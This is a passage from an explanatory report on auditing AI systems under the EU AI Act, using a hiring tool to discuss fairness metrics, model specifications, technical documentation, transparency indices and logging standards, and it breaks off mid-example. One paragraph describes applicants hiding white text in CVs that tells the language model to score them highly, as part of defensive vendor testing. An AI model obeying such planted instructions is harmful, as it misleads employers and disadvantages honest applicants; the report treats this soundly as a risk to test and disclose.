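The tool selected 22.5 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.75. It therefore fails the American four-fifths rule, under which the ratio should be at least 0.8. But it passes a test that compares equally qualified people, because it selected 55 per cent of qualified women and 54 per cent of qualified men. Even if 200 people per group are enough to trust these rates, an auditor can correctly reach opposite verdicts from the same data, depending on the test.

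They differ because half of the men were qualified and only 37.5 per cent of the women. A group's selection rate is

*q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

where *q* is the share of the group that is qualified, *t* is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists, and *f* is the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists. Suppose the tool had treated both sexes exactly alike, with *t* at 54 per cent and *f* at 6 per cent. It would have shortlisted 30 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Had even fewer of the women been qualified, a tool that treated equally qualified people identically would have failed the four-fifths test. In general, when *q* differs between two groups, a tool that does better than chance cannot equalise the selection rates and also keep both *t* and *f* equal.

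Comparing qualified applicants has the advantage of measuring the tool rather than the applicant pool, which the vendor doesn't control. But the result depends on how "qualified" is defined. If the two recruiters required five years of unbroken driving experience, women who had taken parental leave would count as unqualified, and the comparison would miss the problem. Comparing selection rates among all applicants might reveal it. A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool discriminates, but it is a good reason to examine the requirement that produced it.

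At the moment, the vendor mostly chooses the metrics, because Article 9 requires it to define them before testing but doesn't name any. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on bias. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". If the final text leaves that choice to them, companies will largely define the bias that auditors look for.

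The vendor should not choose the fairness metric alone, because it has an interest in the result and the choice favours some applicants over others. An auditor has no mandate to make the choice either. A legislature or an equality authority is better placed to choose the metric for a regulated use such as hiring, after hearing from employers and applicants. The vendor can still settle technical details, such as which stored applications to use. Until an authority has chosen, the vendor should name its metric before the test and publish results for both metrics.

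Zhao's three verdicts concern claims about every action, but they can also be applied to claims about rates. Suppose the employer has lost the outcomes for ten of the women, and its remaining records show 45 women on the shortlist. The ratio is 0.75 if the tool rejected all ten and 0.92 if it shortlisted them all, so the claim that the tool meets the four-fifths rule is undecidable. If only two outcomes were missing, the ratio could not exceed 0.78, and the auditor could report the claim as contradicted.

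### Vague laws, vague purposes and vague training

When a test is hard to write, it helps to find out where the vagueness comes from, because different people have to fix it.

Some of the vagueness is in the law itself. Besides using the word "appropriate", Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges. The article is also unclear about misuse. One provision calls for measures against the risks of using the system as intended. A later paragraph, on choosing those measures, covers all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, which would include misuse. A provider that discovers a dangerous misuse can't be sure from the text how much it has to do about it. Only legislators, courts and regulators can settle such points, though researchers have tried to help. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm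 under the EU AI Act*, for example, proposes "conceptual tests" for what counts as appropriate risk mitigation.

Punzi and colleagues show how much work it takes to apply the act to an actual hiring tool. With a bank's compliance and development teams, they turned seven articles and an annex into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Many of the questions require the vendor to explain its decisions, such as how it chose its evaluation metrics or whether its test data represent the real context of use. The answers let an auditor see and challenge the vendor's choices, but the vendor still has to make those choices itself.

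Providers are responsible for fixing a vague statement of purpose, but they have reasons to leave it vague. A broad purpose appeals to more customers, and stating no purpose might seem to avoid the high-risk duties. The European Commission tries to remove that second advantage in its draft guidelines of May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them, and it will count as high-risk. Forbidding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing encourages them. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, but an assessor would probably follow them.

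This matters most for general-purpose systems, such as chat assistants, which have no single purpose. Since performance means the ability to achieve the intended purpose, nobody can measure such a system's overall performance. A provider can only list particular uses, test each one and exclude the rest. Excluding uses shifts the risk to customers, because a customer that uses the system for an excluded high-risk purpose may become the provider. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a lawyer at the firm William Fry calls this a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might not notice that they have become providers.

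The third place to look is training. Developers have to convert a general goal, such as safe driving, into precise mathematical terms, and *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* warns that a wrong conversion makes the system behave in unintended ways. The article says the training objective is far from the intended use in language models, since developers train them to predict the next piece of text and users give them quite different tasks. It adds that researchers still lack good measures of whether a technical objective matches a policy goal.

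Even a correct objective may not determine how a model behaves. This problem is usually called underspecification, a name it got from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour and colleagues at Google. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. The team trained models to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models scored about the same on ordinary test images but performed differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

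Two versions of the hiring tool could therefore both shortlist 95 qualified drivers from the stored applications and still treat applicants with foreign licences quite differently. The vendor has to write down how the tool should treat foreign licences and then test it on applications that list them, because a clearer law or brochure would not help with this.

### Documents that describe a model's behaviour

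Developers of general-purpose models cannot write such a requirement for every use, so some publish documents about how their models should behave in general. OpenAI's Model Spec contains many named principles with worked examples. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and leaves Claude to weigh them, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. Developers use these documents in training, and in principle an auditor could audit a model against them.

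Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, point out that nobody had systematically audited whether models follow these documents. They propose that, at a minimum, a model should satisfy its developer's document when another of the developer's models acts as the judge. This test is generous because a judge from the same developer may well share the tested model's blind spots. Their software extracts statements from the document, writes prompts to test each one, and has the judge assess the answers. They still found gaps across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements.

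Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the model specs themselves. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing would halve its IT costs. Variants that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

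The researchers expected models to disagree where their instructions are unclear, so they gave the requests to twelve models from four companies. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

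The researchers asked three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. They used the majority verdict and counted "ambiguous" as a failure.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
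| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Within the last group, the share of requests on which all five failed rose from 0.7 per cent where disagreement was lowest to 9.7 per cent where it was highest. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign of faults in the Model Spec, since five quite different answers should usually include an acceptable one. They also found principles that conflict. For example, when a risky request might come from a legitimate researcher, answering it breaks a safety principle and refusing it breaks the instruction to assume best intentions.

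The evidence for contradictions is suggestive but not conclusive. All five models may fail because OpenAI trained them imperfectly, and the researchers inspected examples without showing that no acceptable answer existed. The percentages don't reflect ordinary use, because the requests were designed to cause conflict. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though they chose the Model Spec because it was the only detailed public document of its kind at the time.

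The judges' disagreement with one another is more troubling for an auditor. On 5,000 answers, the Anthropic model flagged 48.1 per cent as faulty, the OpenAI model 35.5 per cent and the Google model 36.5 per cent. Any two agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. The three had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works and received an educational example. Using the same document, the Anthropic model judged the answer compliant, while the OpenAI model flagged it for containing financial advice without a disclaimer. A standard that leads competent readers to opposite verdicts on the same answer isn't yet fit for an audit, at least on that point.

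A document like OpenAI's Model Spec can also be too easy to satisfy. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered nothing, but the judges passed all five. The Model Spec set a minimum and gave little guidance on what a good answer would be.

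Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use disagreements like these to find passages that need a clearer definition or another example. In the loan case, a sentence specifying which financial answers need a disclaimer would probably have been enough.

### How precise the law itself should be

Putting numbers into the law would make it less vague but easier to game. The hiring tool failed the four-fifths test because it shortlisted 45 women and needed 48. The vendor could pass by adding three unqualified women to the shortlist. The ratio would rise to exactly 0.8, but the 34 qualified women the tool had turned away would be no better off. A regulator could object to this under an open-ended duty to avoid discrimination.

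Precise rules also go out of date. If the law had required hiring tools to find 88 qualified applicants for 105 places, that would have been reasonable when recruiters managed 88, but too lenient once ordinary tools found 100. A standard such as "the generally acknowledged state of the art" changes as tools improve. The AI Act also covers medical devices, exams and credit scoring, and no single figure would suit them all. Buscemi and colleagues describe the act as a model of regulatory learning, in which authorities refine their expectations as evidence from real assessments accumulates.

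In the meantime, a vendor cannot know beforehand whether 88 is enough, and authorities in two countries may judge the same tool differently. Buscemi and colleagues report fragmented efforts across companies and member states.

The usual reply is that the law can stay general if technical standards and official guidance supply the detail, since experts can revise those without a new vote in parliament. The EU relies on European technical standards called harmonised standards. Once the EU has officially cited one, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards.

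This is a good reply, but the standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By late October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work. Accuracy originally shared a project with robustness, which began in May 2025 according to DIN, the German standards body. Accuracy has had its own project since August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. International standards for measuring the performance of classification and language systems were also still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

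The accuracy standard may not contain the number the vendor needs either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as not specific to any sector. It may well cover how to choose, measure and report a metric, but it is unlikely to specify how many qualified drivers a shortlist should contain. That figure would have to come from recruitment guidance or from the vendor.

For now the accuracy figure will come from the vendor, but Article 15 limits the problem by requiring the vendor to declare its accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. An auditor can then hold the vendor to its own figure, and a regulator can compare that figure with those of its competitors. The comparison only works if all the vendors measure the same thing, so even short guidance that fixed the metric for hiring tools and left the threshold open would help a great deal.

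## Writing documentation that an outsider can test

After the hiring tool's vendor chooses a metric and a threshold, it has to write them down with the evidence, so that someone who has never met its engineers can check them. An outsider can't check "We tested the tool thoroughly", but can check "On 3 December 2027, version 4.2 shortlisted 95 of the 175 qualified drivers in our test set", because it includes a version, a date, a dataset and a result.

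Researchers proposed formats for this kind of documentation years before any law required it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested datasheets, which record where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Many variants followed, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen frameworks, including system cards, factsheets and "nutrition facts" for AI. These formats were voluntary, but the EU has since made some of this documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, and its law uses the word "datasheets".

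### The main documents and their readers

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to draw up technical documentation, often called the technical file, before it puts the tool on the market. The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, which are outside organisations that EU countries designate to assess certain products. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the minimum contents, which include:

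- the intended purpose, the version and how it relates to earlier versions
- the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions
- any models or tools from other companies, and how the provider used or modified them
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the test methods and metrics, the accuracy for particular groups, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
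- the risk management system, the human oversight measures, changes to the system, and the plan for monitoring it after release.

The signed test reports are probably the most useful item for an auditor, because they name someone who can answer questions. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, small and medium-sized companies may present the same elements in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. But the vendor of a hiring tool assesses itself, so outsiders might not read the file until an authority asks for it, perhaps after a complaint.

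The employer gets a different document, the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must explain the tool's purpose, its accuracy and what could reduce it, known risks, planned changes, human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. But the vendor must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. An employer could therefore receive the overall accuracy figure without the separate figures for men and women, although these belong in the technical file. The employer should ask for them before buying the tool.

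The supplier of the language model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, and must also publish a summary of the training content, according to the law firm Kennedys. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers a Model Documentation Form, which covers architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption, as The Decoder reports. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the form indicates whether each item is for companies building on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping the form current, but the AI Office sees it only on request, according to the Future of Life Institute. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* quotes a warning that following the code is not "conclusive evidence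 of compliance", so a completed form doesn't settle whether the supplier has obeyed the law.

NIST's draft templates for public documentation cover datasets and models but not whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz provide seven main fields for a dataset and eight for a model, such as intended use, training, evaluation and maintenance. Each template requires only the field that identifies the dataset or model. A more detailed default version for models recommends an evaluation section but doesn't require it. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that a document with no test results conforms to the NIST template.

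The templates are this loose because they have to suit every kind of model. A certification scheme could make the recommended fields compulsory. The templates may also change, as NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a final draft to a standards body, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

### What to publish and how much to write

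If the vendor publishes its documentation, researchers, competitors and rejected applicants can look for mistakes in it. A confidential file may have a single reader at an authority, or none. But some of the contents should stay confidential, such as the prompt, which a rival could copy. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less detailed than those for regulators and suggest writing different versions for different readers, though these are harder to maintain.

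The public and confidential versions of a system's documentation can contradict each other. A vendor can reduce this risk by extracting the public version from the confidential file and keeping the same version number and figures. An auditor who has both can then compare them line by line. To judge an accuracy claim, an outsider mostly needs the system version, the size and source of the test set, the metric and the result. Companies sometimes cite trade secrets to justify publishing very little, but these details would not help a competitor much.

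Details about weaknesses are harder to handle because they can help attackers. For example, applicants can hide white text in a CV that tells the language model to give them a high score. Suppose the vendor tries 200 such hidden instructions and six of them work. Publishing those six would be reckless, but if the vendor published nothing, employers wouldn't know to look for hidden text. The vendor could tell employers that 3 per cent of the attacks succeeded and keep the 200 texts in the confidential file, where an auditor could rerun them. Article 13 supports telling employers about the weakness, since it requires the instructions for use to mention known circumstances that may affect the tool's robustness.

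More detail also makes a document harder to read and to keep up to date. A recruiter won't read 600 pages, and the vendor won't revise them after every update. One solution is to write each claim in a single plain sentence for the recruiter and add a reference that the auditor can follow to the evidence.

The vendor also has to decide when to write the documentation. Waiting until release takes less work, but by then the engineer who chose the test data may have left, and the others may misremember the reason for the choice. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend documenting throughout development, with each expert describing their own work and one person coordinating. They admit this takes more resources, and suggest writing partial documents at milestones to keep it manageable. For the hiring tool, a page written on the day of each important choice (the language model, the test set, the cut-off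 score) would probably be enough.

### How complete documentation is in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count for large models. It scored 13 companies on their flagship models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond, and the changes that followed raised the average score by almost ten points.

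The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about how they had built their models:

| Subject | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data, labour, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 13.8 |
| Use, monitoring and policies | 36 | 17.8 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for inputs, and Midjourney and Mistral scored none. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on one of these companies' models can therefore learn little about the model's training from public documents.

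The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop doesn't show that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also mentions the new criteria, though its title states the decline as fact. Specific facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence. For instance, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

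Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents, with 45 fields for each. They found nothing for 135 (56 per cent) of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. The share of empty fields was highest for agents that businesses use to automate workflows (66 per cent) and lowest for chat products (44 per cent). For 25 of the agents, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

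Model cards have similar gaps. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. An auditor would probably want to read about limitations and evaluation first. Verma and colleagues suggest that documentation is poor partly because nobody specifies or enforces the requirements as strictly as in health care.

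Both indices describe products from 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the models. They also measure disclosure, which is different from good documentation. A company can disclose something false and still get the point. In Wan and colleagues' index, it can also get a point for explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. Each indicator has equal weight, so naming a cloud supplier counts as much as evaluating the model's risks. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some products, but did not test how the agents behaved.

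The scores can also make a company look worse than it is, because they leave out confidential documents. A vendor with an excellent technical file would score badly if it published nothing. Staufer and colleagues also excluded agents built for one field, so their figures don't directly cover hiring tools.

A few indicators come close to what an auditor needs. Wan and colleagues give points for publishing the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat an evaluation. They also ask whether a company has measured how much its training data overlap with its test questions, since a model may do well on questions that appeared in its training data. No company disclosed this adequately. A published test score can therefore be accurate but misleading about the model's ability.

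### Tracing five claims

An auditor can find out quickly whether a file has evidence behind it by following a few of its claims back to their source:

1. Number the factual claims in the file and draw five at random, so that the vendor cannot prepare them.
2. Ask the vendor for the dataset, test result or named decision behind each claim. A named decision is a record of who chose what, when and why. Allow two working days, because someone could write a missing record in three weeks.
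3. Check that each record has a date and a responsible person, and concerns the same version of the same system as the claim.
4. Count the claims without such a record, and write down what is missing for each.

Suppose an auditor does this with the hiring tool's technical file in January 2028.

| Claim in the file | What the vendor produces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool shortlisted 95 of 175 qualified drivers | A signed report of 3 December 2027, with the 400 applications and both recruiters' judgements | Traced to a test result |
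| The tool reads CVs in German and English | A datasheet for the test set, which lists 392 German CVs and 8 English ones | Traced to a dataset, but the support is weak |
| A cut-off of 60 balances missed applicants against recruiters' time | Minutes of 12 November 2027, in which the product manager compares cut-offs of 55, 60 and 65 | Traced to a named decision |
| Bias tests found no problems | The language model's card, which covers general questions but no CVs | Not traced |
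| Recruiters can catch the tool's mistakes | A training manual and a picture of the override button | Not traced |

Two of the five claims lack adequate evidence. The vendor can't just delete them, because Annex IV requires the documentation to cover possible discriminatory effects and human oversight. The vendor will have to test the tool for bias, and it should also give recruiters some wrongly scored CVs and count how many they notice.

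The claim about recruiters could easily go untested. Buscemi and colleagues divide their checks for the AI Act into controls, which examine procedures and documents, and tests, which measure what a system does. All seven of their human oversight checks are controls, so a vendor could pass most of them with well-written procedures even if its customers' recruiters approved every score without checking it.

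Five claims are a small sample. If a share *p* of all the claims in a file lack evidence, the chance that five random picks miss every one of them is

(1 − *p*)^5

If 20 per cent of a file's claims are bad, an auditor who checks five at random has about a 33 per cent chance of finding none, so a clean result proves little. The auditor would need to check 14 claims for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one. Two failures out of five are more informative, but the true share of bad claims could still be anywhere between about 5 and 85 per cent. The test is best for deciding whether to review a file in full or send it back first.

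Tracing a claim also doesn't prove it. The datasheet for the CVs is genuine, but eight English CVs are far too few to show that the tool reads English CVs reliably. A signed report may contain errors or fabrications, which the auditor can detect only by rerunning the test or finding an independent record. The method doesn't reveal what the vendor left out either, so the auditor has to compare the file with the list in Annex IV.

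### Typical failures

A file can become outdated without anyone editing it. Suppose the auditor repeats the exercise in April, after the supplier replaced the language model on 10 March. The vendor still calls its tool version 4.2 and produces the same records. But the tests and the choice of cut-off relied on the old model, so all five claims now fail. Article 11 requires the vendor to keep the file up to date. The auditor can usually check this by comparing the model version in the file with the one in the log, and the date of the newest test report with the date of the last change. Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend that the vendor record who last checked the document for accuracy, and when.

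Documentation also fails when it presents facts about the model as if they described the system. The bias claim in the table does this, and the practice seems widespread. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they studied. Most of the chat products relied on documents about the underlying model. An auditor can check each test report for the name of what was tested. A report that names only the language model can't support a claim about which applicants the employer rejects.

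Some text exists only to satisfy an auditor. A vendor might write that it "has implemented appropriate measures to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy", which repeats the law's own words and adds no facts. More specific text can also tell readers little. Staufer and colleagues describe how HubSpot, a business software company, reported that the security firm PacketLabs had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results, so readers can't tell whether the agents passed.

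Laws that require documents may encourage this kind of writing, since a vendor can fill in every heading in Annex IV without learning anything about its product. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". That process can improve a vendor's records, or it can produce a second set that nobody uses. To find out which, the auditor can ask the vendor's engineers when they last opened the file and what they used it to decide. If the product manager read the file's test report before approving the release, the vendor had its own reasons to get the report right.

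## Deciding what to log

The technical file describes how the hiring tool works in general. A rejected applicant wants to know what the tool did with her CV on 14 March, and an auditor needs the log to find out. The vendor has to decide beforehand which events to log, because no one can go back and record an event the system missed. The EU AI Act leaves most of this choice to the vendor.

### What Article 12 requires

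Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technology association, lists three purposes that these logs must serve:

- detecting situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

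The article lists minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. Its log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that no other use in Annex III has such a list. The article therefore doesn't expressly require a hiring log to identify the recruiter who approved a rejection. Mahale adds that all three purposes concern the system as a whole. A vendor could serve them all and still be unable to say which search or model call led to a particular rejection.

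Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months is too short for a yearly audit. If the employer's auditor arrives in mid-January 2029 and the employer has kept only the minimum, the oldest entries date from mid-July 2028. The language model changed on 10 March 2028, so the auditor would have no logs from the new model's first four months. The employer could avoid this by keeping logs for about 14 months, or by having the auditor collect a copy every quarter.

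The duty also covers only logs that a company controls. In the hiring system, the vendor holds the scores, the employer holds the emails, and the language model's supplier holds a record of each model call. Mahale notes that no single company has to hold the whole sequence. The supplier is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring tool, so the six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to its records. The vendor would have to secure them by contract or make its own copy of every request and answer.

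### From purposes to events

The law leaves the detail of what to record to the harmonised standard, but the Commission's formal request for that standard refers back to the law. Mahale found that the request's specification for logging is 32 words long and requires the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12. The experts drafting the standard have therefore had to supply the content themselves.

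Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical specification for logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. In November, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is further behind. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, put it out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plan to publish it on 30 May 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). That would give vendors six months to apply it before the high-risk duties begin.

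The first edition may also contain known faults. To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft may skip its final vote if the consultation response is positive, and that they will then address the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The draft of prEN 18229-1, available as the Slovenian Institute for Standardization's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sorts the events to log by purpose. A vendor could apply its main classes to the hiring system like this:

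| Class of event in the draft | What the hiring system might record |
|---|---|
| Events that help analyse hazardous situations | A CV the tool could not open; hidden text addressed to the language model; a sudden fall in women's pass rate |
| Signs of a possible substantial modification | A new version of the language model; a new cut-off score; a new permission for the agent |
| Events for monitoring after release | Every score, with the version that produced it and the final outcome |
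| Events that help the deployer monitor the system | Every approval or reversal by a recruiter, with the time; a growing queue of unreviewed rejections |

The draft also has a sensible clause on continually reassessing which events to log. For example, a vendor that first learns of hidden text in CVs a year after releasing its system should start logging such text then.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard, focuses more on how a vendor chooses events and what an entry contains. The vendor must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log. An entry can include a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a severity level. An event in normal operation, an automated check or a human intervention can trigger logging.

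Two vendors could follow this draft and produce quite different logs, because each makes its own risk assessment. But each must explain and justify its criteria for choosing events in its technical documentation. An auditor who finds that the hiring tool doesn't record recruiters' reversals can ask why, and if the vendor never considered recording them, that counts as an audit finding.

According to VDE's summary, much of the information the draft requires concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations and retries. Error logs help developers repair software, but a discriminatory rejection may involve no error. The tool reads the CV, gives it 58 points, compares that with the cut-off of 60 and sends the rejection email, just as its developers intended. The draft also includes users' requests, their outcomes and unwanted bias among the events that can trigger logging, and a vendor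 of a hiring tool should begin with those.

### What a record must contain to answer a legal question

A job applicant rejected by an AI agent may ask whether a recruiter could have stopped the rejection. A log entry showing that the agent sent an email at 10:02:17 on 14 March, and that its permissions allowed this, may be accurate, but it doesn't help her find out.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when a record can answer such a question. It covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, and it starts from a simple definition: a record answers a question if some procedure could reliably work out the true answer from what the record contains. Legal questions often ask whether an event of a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. To answer one, the record must contain both of these:

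- a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category, for example by marking a file as protected personal data
- the relation on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from, or who had authority at that moment.

A record with neither can raise a suspicion but can't establish a finding. Janssen applies the criterion to four questions, assuming a plain log that records only what the system did, when, and whether it had permission.

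| Question | What the plain log leaves out | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether the content was protected and whether the channel led outside | A type for the data and a type for the channel |
| Was a human able to intervene? | Whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop the action | Who could override the system, and how long they had |
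| Did the information barrier hold? | Whether the message that went out drew on the confidential source | A link from the reading to the sending, and the side of the barrier each was on |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | Whether someone had granted it, whether it covered the action, and whether anyone had revoked it | The scope of the authority and the times at which it began and ended |

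To answer the applicant's question about human intervention, the log would have to record when her rejection reached a recruiter's queue, which recruiter had the power to stop it, and when the email was sent. If the rejection reached the queue at 10:02:15 and the email was sent at 10:02:17, the recruiter had two seconds to stop it. An auditor could then find that nobody had a real chance to intervene, even if the system had an override button.

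Suppose an organisation has an information barrier between two AI agents. Agent A may read a "deal room", a store of confidential company information that could move share prices. Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. Each agent has permission for what it does, so a control that checks one action at a time finds nothing wrong. The organisation breaks the rules only if information that A read ends up in a message that B sends. A plain log shows that A read something and B sent something, and these two entries look the same whether or not the barrier held. An auditor could tell the difference if the log also traced the content of B's message back to its sources and marked which of them were confidential.

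An employer could face the same problem. Many employers ask applicants about disability or ethnicity on a separate form, which they use only for statistics. If one agent compiles the statistics and another writes comments on candidates, the employer may have to prove that nothing from the form reached the comments.

Janssen describes the limits of such links. Software can trace information only where it can observe it moving, so it loses track when a model summarises a document without keeping the sources, when information stays inside the model's internal state, or when a person reads one screen and types into another. This is a serious restriction, because summarising documents is a large part of what language-model agents do. In the hiring case, it would be safer to give the two agents no shared memory or files. The auditor could then check that the agents are separate, which is far easier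 than tracing every comment.

The criterion is nearly true by definition, because Janssen assumes that a log lacks a certain fact and concludes that nobody can find the fact there. Its importance depends on what companies' logs contain, and Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if the logs in use already carry types and relations. To test this, Janssen plans to have three panels of practitioners in fields such as auditing and data protection answer the four questions about the same cases. One panel would receive plain logs, the second would also receive the links between events, and the third would receive the logs with both the links and the legal types. If the panel with plain logs did as well as the panel with links and types, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not yet recruited the panels.

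Requiring both typing and a relation for every question also seems too strict. The question about protected data needs two types but apparently no separate relation, and Janssen's own plan for the experiment allows for a question that depends on typing alone. A vendor can apply the criterion more modestly by writing down the questions it expects and checking what each answer depends on.

The vendor doesn't have to put legal labels in the log. Janssen accepts anything functionally equivalent, and if the log contains the text of an email, an auditor can decide later whether it was a rejection. It is probably better for the system to record plain facts and for lawyers to keep a separate table that assigns them to legal categories. Lawyers can correct the table when a court reads the law differently, whereas labels in the log would still reflect the vendor's view of the law at the time they were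 applied.

The criterion doesn't cover whether a decision was sensible, or fairness and other properties that depend on many decisions together. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. In one example, a bank's software gives a payment a fraud score of 0.72. Payments scoring 0.75 or higher go to a reviewer, so this one passes, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator can reproduce the decision from the score and the threshold but can't tell whether 0.75 was a suitable threshold for that type of payment.

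Solozobov proposes six groups of fields for a decision record: the context, the logic, the boundary with other systems, indicators of quality, human overrides, and timing. Systems that follow fixed rules fill five of the six almost automatically, but agents fully fill none. Solozobov reached these results by analysing types of system on paper, so they are better evidence of where to expect gaps than of the quality of any company's logs. In the hiring tool, each logged score should refer to the document in which someone explained the cut-off, which would take little work.

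### Which step caused the rejection

An agent may take 40 steps before it rejects an applicant. The log can list them all in the right order and still not show which one made the difference. Mahale explains the difficulty with an artificial chain of four steps, simple enough to work out by hand:

1. An idle step, which cannot affect the outcome.
2. A retrieval, which returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. In the hiring example, 1 could mean that the agent found a valid driving licence.
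3. Another idle step.
4. A tool call, which copies the retrieval's result nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval result and the tool call result. In the run under investigation, the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call copied it, so the outcome was 1.

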